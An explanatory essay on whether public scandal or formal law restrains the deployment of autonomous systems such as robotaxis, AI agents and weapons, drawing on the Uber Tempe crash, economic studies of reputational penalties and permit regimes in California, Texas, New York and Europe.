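# What restrains the deployment of autonomous systems: scandal and reputation, or formal law

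## What does it mean to say that law or scandal restrains an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, software agents that browse the web and make purchases for their users, and some weapons. The companies that build these systems sometimes delay a launch, limit its scale or withdraw the system afterwards. People usually explain this by saying either that the law forced the company to act or that the company feared losing customers, staff, investors and political goodwill after a public disaster.

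In March 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) reports that Uber then took its test vehicles off the roads of four US cities. Eight months later it brought them back, limited to 25 miles per hour and barred from driving at night or in wet weather. The restraint on Uber could have come from law, scandal, or both.

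### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the first scale had ten levels and came from Sheridan and Verplank's work on remotely operated undersea equipment. The car industry uses six levels, numbered zero to five, from the standards body SAE International.

A level two driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) gives the example of lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control, and states "You are driving", even with both feet off the pedals. A local driverless taxi is at level four, so nobody inside has to take over, and the car may have no steering wheel.

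Chesterman puts the important division between levels two and three, where the machine takes over the job of watching the road. Uber's car was nominally at level two. Uber had hired a safety driver to intervene, but police concluded that the driver had most likely been watching a streamed television show for the twenty minutes before the crash. Because a level describes what the human should be doing, which may differ from what the human does, driver assistance is worth considering here even though it is not strictly autonomy.

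A chatbot is autonomous only in a limited sense. Nobody at the company approves an answer before the user reads it, but the answer is just text, and the user decides what to do with it. An AI agent also has tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, so it can act on the world directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents of three types: chat products with tools, browser agents and agents for businesses.

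Developers partly decide how much an agent does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far the developer has designed an agent to work without its user. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent consults an approver only when it hits an obstacle or a step that needs permission, and an observer just watches. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability and from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. A capable agent with a browser and a file system can have low autonomy if it must ask before each action. So a company can restrain a system by making it ask permission, without making it less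 capable.

Military systems are harder to classify. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that the definition includes weapons an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the specific targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A targeting aid sifts incoming data and proposes targets or courses of action to a commander, but does not fire. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, says it is unclear where such software fits in the Pentagon's definitions, which the White House had just ordered the department to review. A commander with a long list of proposed targets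 and little time may approve them with little scrutiny, much as the safety driver in Tempe supervised the car.

Here too the level of autonomy is partly a choice. The Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator decides whether it attacks.

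### Deployment and restraint

Legal definitions of deployment differ in what they exclude. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it (text published by Counsel Stack). A company that runs a model only for its own staff has therefore not deployed it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, includes a provider's own use in "putting into service" but excludes real-world testing that meets the Act's requirements.

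Neither boundary suits this question well. Uber was still testing its car when the car killed someone. It is more useful to say that a company has deployed a system once the system's actions can affect people outside the team building it.

Law or scandal restrains an autonomous system when it leads a company to delay, narrow, redesign or withdraw a deployment it would otherwise have gone ahead with as planned. Narrowing a deployment means running the system in fewer places, for fewer users or under easier conditions, as Uber did when it banned night driving. Redesign changes the system itself, for instance by adding an approval step. Withdrawal can be temporary or permanent. Uber withdrew its system, then brought it back for narrower use.

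Law or scandal restrains a deployment only if the deployment would otherwise have gone ahead. A company that shelves a product because it does not work has not been restrained by either. From outside, the decision can look exactly like caution, and the company has every reason to call it that.

### The legal instruments

Law here means control by public bodies, whether legislatures, agencies or courts. It has six main instruments for restraining a deployment.

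- A ban forbids a system or a use outright. The United Nations set 2026 as its target for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but governments still disagree about what the term covers.
- Prior approval forbids deployment until an authority has granted a permit or certificate. An authority that can grant a permit can usually suspend it too, so this instrument also works after launch.
- A reporting duty makes the company disclose something. Under SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, with a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report safety incidents. The duty stops no launch by itself, but it gives other people grounds to object.
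- A recall is a legally supervised correction of a safety defect in vehicles already in use, often made by software update. US law obliges manufacturers to notify NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, of safety defects and to provide a free remedy.
- A fine is a payment to the state for breaking a rule.
- Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, enforced through lawsuits. It restrains a deployment only if the company expects the bill and acts on that expectation beforehand.

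In the EU's AI Act, a "recall" means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. This is closer to a withdrawal than to an American recall, which can be a software fix.

### The groups behind reputation

An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not the public hears of it. It becomes a scandal when the public widely blames the company, though some scandals begin instead with a leaked document or a disclosure. The reputational penalty is what the company then loses because others no longer want to deal with it, excluding fines, damages and repair costs.

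Five groups can impose that penalty. Customers can leave, employees can protest or resign, investors can sell, and business partners can end contracts. Officials can withdraw the goodwill a company needs when it seeks a permit, a subsidy or a government order. The economic theory of reputation addresses whether any of these groups will act when the victim is a stranger, such as a pedestrian.

Fortune (2025) reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in that year's annual filings, up from 12% in 2023. The count comes from The Conference Board, a business research group. In its *AI risks disclosure 2025* (2025), Brian Campbell calls reputational risk the most immediate and visible threat, since one lapse can provoke customers, investors and regulators at once. These disclosures are weak evidence of restraint, because listing a risk takes almost no effort and securities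 law requires the filing.

### Why the two are hard to separate

The first difficulty in separating scandal from law is that officials belong to both. A regulator who reads about a crash in the newspaper is part of the scandal's audience and may also have the power to suspend a permit. A company that expects a suspension may park its vehicles first and call the decision voluntary. In that case, the law helped restrain the company even though no one issued a legal order.

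Most American car recalls are labelled "voluntary", but many followed a decision by the regulator, NHTSA, to investigate, according to *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled*, by the car-shopping site Edmunds. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, by the law firm Honigman, reports that manufacturers recalled more than 27 million vehicles in 2024 and that the vast majority of recalls began with little or no involvement from the agency. NHTSA's figures for 2000 to 2019 are consistent with both accounts. The agency influenced 2,688 of 14,791 recalls, about 18%, but these covered 344 million of the 679 million vehicles, tyres, child seats and other items recalled, slightly more than half. In 2019 alone, 57 influenced recalls covered 29.1 million items, while the other 909 covered 24.0 million. The regulator therefore influences few recalls, but many of the big ones. The law also applies to the remaining recalls,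 because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report and fix it whether or not anyone is investigating.

Law also shapes reputation. The legal scholar Roy Shapira argues in *Law and Reputation* that courts and investigators produce, as a by-product, the facts on which the public judges a company, such as what managers knew, when they knew it and whether they could have stopped the harm. He interviewed forty investigative reporters, analysed twenty years of prizewinning investigations, and concluded that court documents, regulators' reports and freedom-of-information requests were the most important source for such journalism. After the Tempe crash, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but that this function had been disabled to avoid erratic driving. This made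 the crash look like the result of someone's decision rather than an accident, and the public learned of it through an official investigation because no bystander could have seen it.

### A test for each case

Since a single restraint can have both causes, it helps to put the same four questions to every case.

1. What set the restraint off? It may have been a crash, a leak, a letter from a regulator, a staff petition or a new statute.
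2. Which power or loss made it bind? This asks what the company would have suffered by carrying on, such as a suspended permit, a lawsuit, departing engineers or a cancelled contract.
3. What would have happened without each? Take away the legal power and keep the public anger, then do the reverse.
4. How long did it last? A pause of two weeks and the end of a programme are different outcomes, even if they start with the same press release.

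The first two questions often have different answers. A scandal may prompt a restraint that only a legal power makes binding, and anyone who looks only at what prompted the restraint will credit the scandal alone.

The third question is the hard one because nobody can rerun the case, but other evidence can partly substitute. Dates show whether the company acted before or after the official order, and the terms show whether it went further than the order required. It also helps to compare companies that faced the same law without the scandal, or a similar scandal under different law. Sometimes either law or scandal would have been enough alone, so removing one would have changed nothing and neither looks necessary. In those cases, the only clues left may be how deep the restraint went and how long it lasted.

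If one supplier withdraws and another provides the same thing to the same user, the first supplier has been restrained, but little changes for anyone else. This is called displacement, and it matters most where the customer is determined and has several suppliers to choose from.

### The competing answers

One answer is that reputation is the main restraint. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a theoretical case for this in 2010, arguing that where market forces are strong, manufacturers will invest in safety to protect their reputations, so product liability adds too little to justify its cost. *Driving across the uncanny valley*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, makes a more journalistic case, attributing missed deadlines for driverless cars mostly to a small number of high-profile deaths. If this answer is right, companies should be cautious even where no authority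 could force them to be, and less cautious once public attention moves on.

Others think that law restrains autonomous systems. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that without sufficient regulation and clear industry standards, driverless-car companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly. On this view, restraint should be strong where an authority can revoke a permit, and weak or brief where there is nothing to revoke, however great the public outcry.

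Shapira rejects the choice between law and reputation because he thinks that without lawsuits, the market would lose much of the information it uses to punish bad companies. Scholars who would let reputation replace liability, by contrast, assume that the market would punish bad companies just as well. ECGI's *Roy Shapira on Law & Reputation* describes law and reputation as a feedback loop in which each informs and enables the other. The cases to look for are therefore those where one is missing, such as a scandal with no investigation behind it or a legal finding that nobody reported.

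The last answer is that cost, competition and technical limits matter more than either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast each round of real-world testing could grow. They see a similar gap between what AI agents can do and what they can do reliably. A company facing that gap may hold back even without pressure from regulators or reporters. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that regulation played a "small but helpful role" in driverless cars, but also that losing its licence was a large part of why Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, fell behind its rival Waymo. Those two judgements seem slightly inconsistent, unless a power that officials rarely use can still decide the outcome when they do. Narayanan and Kapoor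 also doubt that the experience with cars carries over to every kind of AI. After a crash, it is fairly easy to trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds have caused, and neither the market nor regulators have done much to restrain the companies that run them.

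## Why would fear of scandal make a company hold back, and when would it not?

A company that people trust can charge more, hire more easily and win contracts on better terms. If it loses that trust by cutting a corner on safety, it can lose money for years in exchange for a one-time saving. Economists therefore expect a company to hold back a risky product when the future business the company could lose is worth more than the profit from going ahead. Fear of scandal only works if people learn of the harm and have business with the company that they can withdraw.

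### Do lawsuits add anything to reputation?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, asked how much safer products become because injured customers can sue. They thought the effect was probably small for widely sold products such as cars and drugs. Customers already avoid products they believe are dangerous, and regulators set standards. Journalists and officials also watch popular products closely, and a company with large sales has more to lose.

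The article lists steep falls in sales after scandals. Tylenol, a painkiller, went from 35% of its market to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996, when an outbreak of E. coli killed one customer and made sixty others ill. Audi's car sales dropped by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated by themselves. Losses like these would frighten any manufacturer, but they only roughly reflect how safe a product is. Tylenol had recovered to 24% of its market by that December, helped by tamper-resistant packaging and free coupons. A US study later attributed Audi's problem to the drivers, so customers may have punished the company for a defect that its cars did not have.

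Polinsky and Shavell accept that many harms may barely affect sales, because the injuries are minor, rare, hard to trace to the product, delayed by years or concealed. If customers know that a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of injuries, they will pay for it, and the manufacturer will fit it without any law. But if customers do not understand that a shield on a lawnmower stops the blades from throwing stones, they will not pay extra for it, and the manufacturer may fit it only because it fears a lawsuit.

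Their evidence that lawsuits add little comes mainly from three industries. Makers of light aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents did not fall any faster. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year to 217, but the vaccine did not change. For cars, John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. Legal expenses also come to more than a dollar for each dollar that victims receive through the courts. Their case against liability relies on markets and regulation together, so it gives little support to leaving safety to reputation alone.

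Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that Polinsky and Shavell held liability to a test they never applied to markets or regulators. Polinsky and Shavell's evidence that markets restrain companies was a handful of sales slumps, and markets react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits also produce some of the news that customers and regulators react to, which is close to Shapira's point about court documents. If so, a study that credits reputation may partly be measuring the effect of liability. Even if liability and regulation duplicate each other, that does not show which one to abolish.

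Both sides cite Graham's work on cars. Besides his statistics, he examined five safety problems individually, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could rupture and explode. Ford modified the tanks of older Pintos that the new federal standard did not cover, even though this could have looked like an admission of guilt in court. Polinsky and Shavell stress that liability was not necessary in any of the five cases, because other pressures would eventually have brought the same improvements. Goldberg and Zipursky stress that Graham thought liability had contributed to the improvements in most cases and sometimes brought them sooner. Both readings are fair, but waiting for other pressures to work can mean years of avoidable injuries.

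George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large firms in 1983 and found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did. But the executives often could not tell from the lawsuits what they should change. Goldberg and Zipursky complain that Polinsky and Shavell gave such findings no serious attention.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to make a strong case that serious harm will follow. In his view, if inventors must prove safety in advance, many will never get to show what their inventions can do, and the public will not know what it has missed. Delaying driverless cars, for example, could mean more deaths caused by human drivers. Thierer expects some new products to cause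 harm, which he would deal with afterwards through lawsuits, existing consumer law, industry standards and public pressure. He makes an exception for harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

Thierer would therefore keep liability and do without most prior approval, while Polinsky and Shavell would keep safety regulation and do without much of the liability. All three expect concern for reputation to provide much of the restraint on companies.

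### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability apply only when a company harms its own customers. A pizza parlour that gives its customers food poisoning will lose business, they observe, but one whose delivery vehicles hit pedestrians probably will not. They therefore think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in that quarter to $23.6 billion in the next. This is weak evidence that the spill did not hurt sales, because oil prices also affect revenue, but the spill gave motorists no reason to think worse of Exxon's petrol.

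Economists can use share prices to estimate the reputational penalty for an accident or misconduct. They find the day the news broke and estimate from earlier trading how the company's shares normally move with the market. They treat any fall beyond that as the effect of the news, then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs. The remainder is their estimate of the penalty, which also includes anything they forgot to subtract.

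The reputational penalty for fraud is large. Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, found that damage to reputation accounted for most of companies' losses after an accusation. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a research summary by an asset manager, puts the share at over 90%.

The results for pollution are very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. By Mirova's account, they measured share prices over two days around the first press report and had documented fines for 148 of the cases. Share prices fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost the companies, and they fell more where those penalties were larger. The study found no significant reputational penalty beyond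 this loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the same result and found no significant reputational penalty on average in newer data either.

Comparing fraud with pollution is risky because the two differ in more than who the victims are. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares offences with different victims within one system of regulation, in Britain. In the United States, news of an investigation, a verdict and a fine can come out over several years, which makes it hard to tell what moved the share price. British financial regulators used to announce nothing until they had finished a case and fixed the fine, and shareholders there almost never sue. The study started with 341 cases from 2001 to January 2011 and kept 40 involving listed companies,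 leaving out any where news had leaked, the payment was unclear or other news could have moved the share price.

In 26 of the 40 cases, the companies had harmed customers or investors, for instance by mis-selling financial products. Their shares fell an average of 2.62% over three days, after adjusting for market movements, and did not recover in the following ten days. In the other 14 cases, the victims were third parties, and the shares rose 0.24%, which was not statistically significant. The average reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, and it did not depend on the fine's size.

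Half the companies paid 0.01% of their market value or less, which makes the factor of nine less impressive. The wrongs against third parties, which included weak checks on money laundering and failures to report share trades, were also mild compared with a death on the road. When Armour and colleagues added the messier cases back, the average losses shrank, but the gap between the two groups remained.

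Air crashes are closer to the dangers of driverless cars. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that aircraft manufacturers lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structural soundness. Regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that airlines' shares fell when the airline was to blame for a crash but not when it was blameless. Investors can only make that distinction if someone, usually an official investigator, establishes the cause of the crash.

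Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, are more sceptical. They also saw large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to investors making short-term bets. They argue that such losses give an airline no direct reason to become safer. The objection applies to all these studies to some extent, because they measure how investors reacted after the event. It is an inference that managers had held something back beforehand for fear of such a reaction.

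None of these studies covers an autonomous system, and the method would be hard to apply to some such systems. It requires a company with listed shares, and a crash by one robotaxi may hardly show in the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, which owns Waymo.

The pattern still suggests where to expect restraint. Passengers in a driverless taxi and users of a chatbot are customers, while pedestrians, civilians near a military target and people defrauded by someone else's AI agent are strangers. But a crash with a pedestrian probably hurts a driverless-taxi company more than it would hurt a pizza parlour. Diners learn nothing about the pizza from a delivery driver's crash, but the software that hit the pedestrian will also drive the taxi company's next passenger, who has good reason to worry. An AI agent that defrauds strangers may be doing what its user wants, in which case the user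 has no such reason to leave.

### A worked example

A simple formula combines these conditions. Let G be the company's gain from deploying a system, p the chance of an incident, q the chance that the incident becomes public, L the legal cost and R the reputational penalty. A company that cares only about its expected profit deploys if:

G > p × q × (L + R)

The legal cost also depends on the chance of publicity, assuming nobody sues over a harm they cannot trace to the company.

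Suppose a company would gain $50 million from a deployment that has a 2% chance of an incident. An incident would bring $10 million in legal costs and, if the people who deal with the company cared about the harm, a reputational penalty of $3 billion.

| Invented case | Chance of publicity (q) | Reputational penalty (R) | Expected cost | Does the company deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | 90% | $3 billion | $54 million | No |
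| Hidden harm | 5% | $3 billion | $3 million | Yes |
| Visible harm to strangers, which customers ignore | 90% | $0 | $0.18 million | Yes |

In the first case, the expected cost is 0.02 × 0.9 × $3.01 billion, or about $54 million, nearly all of it from damage to the company's reputation. In the third case, the company faces only the legal cost, which would have to rise from $10 million to almost $2.8 billion before the company held back.

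Even the first result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the chance of publicity drops below 83%, the company deploys. The example also assumes a reputational penalty 300 times the legal cost. With the factor of about nine from the British cases, the penalty would be $90 million and the expected cost only $1.8 million, so the company would deploy even though the harm was visible. A penalty in the billions is plausible mainly where one incident can end a whole programme, as arguably happened at Cruise.

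Suppose the company can also halve the chance of an incident by redesigning the system. The expected cost of visible harm falls to about $27 million, and deployment becomes profitable again if the redesign costs less than about $23 million. Fear of scandal can therefore lead the company to make the product safer rather than abandon it. If the harm is hidden, the same redesign would save the company only $1.5 million, so it has little reason to make the change.

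Halving the chance that an incident becomes public reduces a company's expected cost as much as halving the chance of an incident. A company that keeps incidents quiet therefore saves as much as one that prevents them, and secrecy may well be cheaper. Reporting duties and official investigations make secrecy harder, so they can strengthen the fear of scandal even if they don't increase fines or damages.

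### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, whether through legal costs or reputational penalties. In 1986, Steven Shavell described the legal side as the "judgment proof" problem, in which someone who could not pay for a harm in full has too little reason to avoid causing it. Limited liability also protects shareholders, who can lose the value of their shares but not their other assets.

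Suppose the invented company is worth $5 billion, and its next system has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. Everyone would hear of it, so q is 100%. The expected harm is $2.5 billion, fifty times the company's gain of $50 million. But the company can lose only the $5 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $25 million. It deploys the system because that loss is smaller than the gain.

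The company would hold back only if the chance of catastrophe were above 1%, but the expected harm exceeds its gain once the chance is above 0.01%. Between those two figures, the company would take the risk, and other people would bear most of the harm if a catastrophe happened. Higher damages or greater public anger would not change its decision, because it would already lose everything it has in a catastrophe.

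The problem is worse for companies with little to lose, such as a start-up about to run out of money. A large group can also limit its losses by putting a dangerous product in a subsidiary with few assets. Big, rich companies have more at stake, although Armour and colleagues found that the reputational penalty was smaller for larger firms. Managers may still hold back because they have consciences, could go to prison or might be among the victims. The formula leaves out these motives, which will matter more to some managers than to others.

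One remedy is to require companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, so that someone can pay for more of the possible damage. The insurer has its own reason to check how safe the system is, but it will cap its coverage, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed the cap. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation works better than liability when those who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm also leaves room for rules that apply in advance. Prior approval avoids the judgment-proof problem because an authority can refuse a permit before any harm occurs, however little the company owns.

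## Where does the law require permission before deployment?

Governments commonly require permission to deploy vehicles, aircraft and medical devices, but rarely to deploy chatbots or AI agents. A state that requires permits for driverless taxis can keep them off its streets by granting none, even if there has never been a scandal.

### California's two agencies

A company needs permission from two agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

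In California, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the current rules in April, each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The DMV grants the permit only if it is satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, a test that covers pedestrians as well as passengers.

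The permit covers only the areas, types of road, hours and vehicle models in the application, so the company needs new approval each time it expands. The DMV can also reduce the fleet, shorten the hours or require a human in the car. It can suspend the permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard or that the company misrepresented safety information, and the suspension continues while the company waits for a hearing. The DMV suspended Cruise in 2023 under an earlier version of these rules.

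The mileage minimum probably doesn't hold back a serious company. CBT News reports that Waymo drove more than 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023, and obtained seven approvals, before it could charge for driverless rides. That mileage is about 260 times today's minimum for one phase.

The CPUC's approval takes time too. It reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as harassment, hostile people outside the car and help for disabled passengers. By the dates in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo's first application took eight months, from December 2022 to August 2023, and two later expansions took six and eight weeks. For the next expansion, the DMV approved the new areas and a new vehicle on 21 November 2025, Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January 2026, and the CPUC approved the plan on 14 August 2026. Waymo therefore waited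 almost nine months after the DMV's approval before it could carry paying passengers there, although it spent the first two months preparing its application.

San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trams, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as an example. The CPUC's staff ruled the protest out of scope. But in May they had asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions and how it stops children from riding alone. The CPUC does not say what prompted the questions, but the power cut may well have been one reason, in which case an incident shaped even a decision made before deployment.

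California cities cannot veto driverless car deployments. The CPUC had earlier refused to give them that power because it did not want a patchwork of local rules. San Francisco challenged Waymo's permit in court and lost in 2025 (Perkins Coie, *CPUC Did Not Abuse Its Discretion Issuing Driverless AV Deployment Permit*).

### Texas and Nevada

Until recently, a company could run driverless taxis in Texas without a state permit. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver to get state authorisation. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

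Texas now requires a company to get authorisation before it operates autonomous vehicles. Operating without it is a criminal offence, with a separate offence for each day. To apply, the company states in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, meet federal standards, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails. If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it. The statute sets no minimum test mileage and requires no safety case, so the authorisation mostly shows that the company has made the required statements.

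Texas also has less power to stop a service. The department can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to update a document, but if it finds that a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, it must first give the company a reasonable period to fix the problem. A company that loses its authorisation can request a hearing, and if none takes place within 60 days of the final decision, it gets the authorisation back automatically. Cities may not regulate driverless vehicles. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced an online form for public complaints about serious safety concerns, so enforcement may often begin with an incident.

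Nevada regulators approved three companies in August 2026 to run driverless taxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) gives the first-year limits as 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and a company called Aviari. Tesla had asked for exactly 5,000, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026), so the limit restrains Tesla only if it decides to run more vehicles than it had planned.

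### Federal, European and British rules

State permits matter so much because the US government does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard covers software's ability to drive, so a company can put driverless software in an ordinary car without federal permission. It needs an exemption if the vehicle itself breaks a standard, for instance because it has no mirrors. Federal law has long capped such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year.

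NHTSA relies on recalls and crash reports. In 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a level two driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2025 it relaxed the order and gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The order lets NHTSA find defects that companies might prefer not to disclose, but only after the cars are on the road.

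In the EU, by contrast, a manufacturer must submit each type of vehicle to a national authority, which tests it and issues an approval that is valid in every member state. In 2022 the EU adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles, initially for at most 1,500 cars of each type a year. Member states still decide where such vehicles may operate, so a vehicle could be approved but not allowed to operate as a taxi anywhere.

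Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before anyone can legally use it as self-driving. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. It planned to bring the full system into force in late 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services earlier under separate permits. The local taxi-licensing authority must consent to any taxi-like service, which gives British cities a veto that cities in California and Texas lack.

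### The same cars in different cities

Waymo offers the best test of what these rules do. Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company was selling driverless rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, but its New York City permit required a trained specialist behind the wheel. The law in New York was different, while the company, its technology and the crash news available to the public were the same.

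New York requires drivers to keep one hand on the wheel, which a driverless car cannot do. *New York hits the brakes on robotaxi expansion plan* describes this rule as essentially keeping out companies like Waymo. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed an exception that would have let companies apply to run driverless services outside New York City, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). She withdrew it the next month for lack of support, including among legislators. New York City's pilot of eight Waymo cars expired on 31 March, and in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026), the transport writer David Zipper saw no eagerness from the mayor to revive it.

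Waymo said it was disappointed and remained committed to bringing its service to New York, which is good evidence that the law was restraining a deployment the company wanted. This restraint did not require a scandal in New York, although public mistrust may have made the old law harder to change.

Boston is a less certain case. Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reports that in October 2025 city councillors proposed to ban driverless cars until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and to require a human operator in the car even after that. But this was only a proposal, and the technology may not have been ready. GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025) reports that a city official, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, told a council hearing that July that Waymo had not shown it could operate "in a place like Boston".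 Waymo might have started slowly in New York even without the law there, because New York also has crowded streets and snow.

Jobs are also an issue in San Diego, where taxi industry representatives asked the CPUC to refuse Waymo's expansion. A legal bar can therefore have little to do with how dangerous a system is, and can even keep out a system that would prevent injuries. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California both supported Waymo's application.

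Tesla is a second, weaker comparison. IT之家 cites a Tesla shareholder report saying that the company's unsupervised service was growing in Austin, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still needed safety drivers. Yet Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla told the CPUC in February that its service still relied on drivers inside the cars in both places. Tesla has also hardly tried to get through California's system. It has held a permit to test with a safety driver since 2014, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, but Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* found that it had again logged no test miles. It could carry passengers in the Bay Area because California treats a level two car with a human driver as an ordinary car. The permit rules may have deterred Tesla from removing the driver there, or its software may not have been good enough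 to pass.

Heavy trucks allow a clearer comparison between California and Texas. California banned driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more until April 2026. Texas had no such ban, and Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar. No law required the observer, which was a milder restraint than California's ban.

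### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation regulators go further than California's DMV by approving the design, the manufacturing and the operator separately. The Chinese company EHang received design certification for its EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft with no pilot, in October 2023 after a process of almost three years. It got permission for mass production in April 2024, and the first operators received certificates to carry paying passengers in March 2025. In the United States, an operator normally has to keep a small drone in sight, and companies that wanted to fly further have needed individual permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August 2025 the FAA proposed standard rules to replace most of these case-by-case decisions, but operators would still need a permit or certificate.

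Medical devices show that prior approval can work for software. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had first tested it in a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics. The FDA has cleared most AI devices since then under an easier standard, that they be "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

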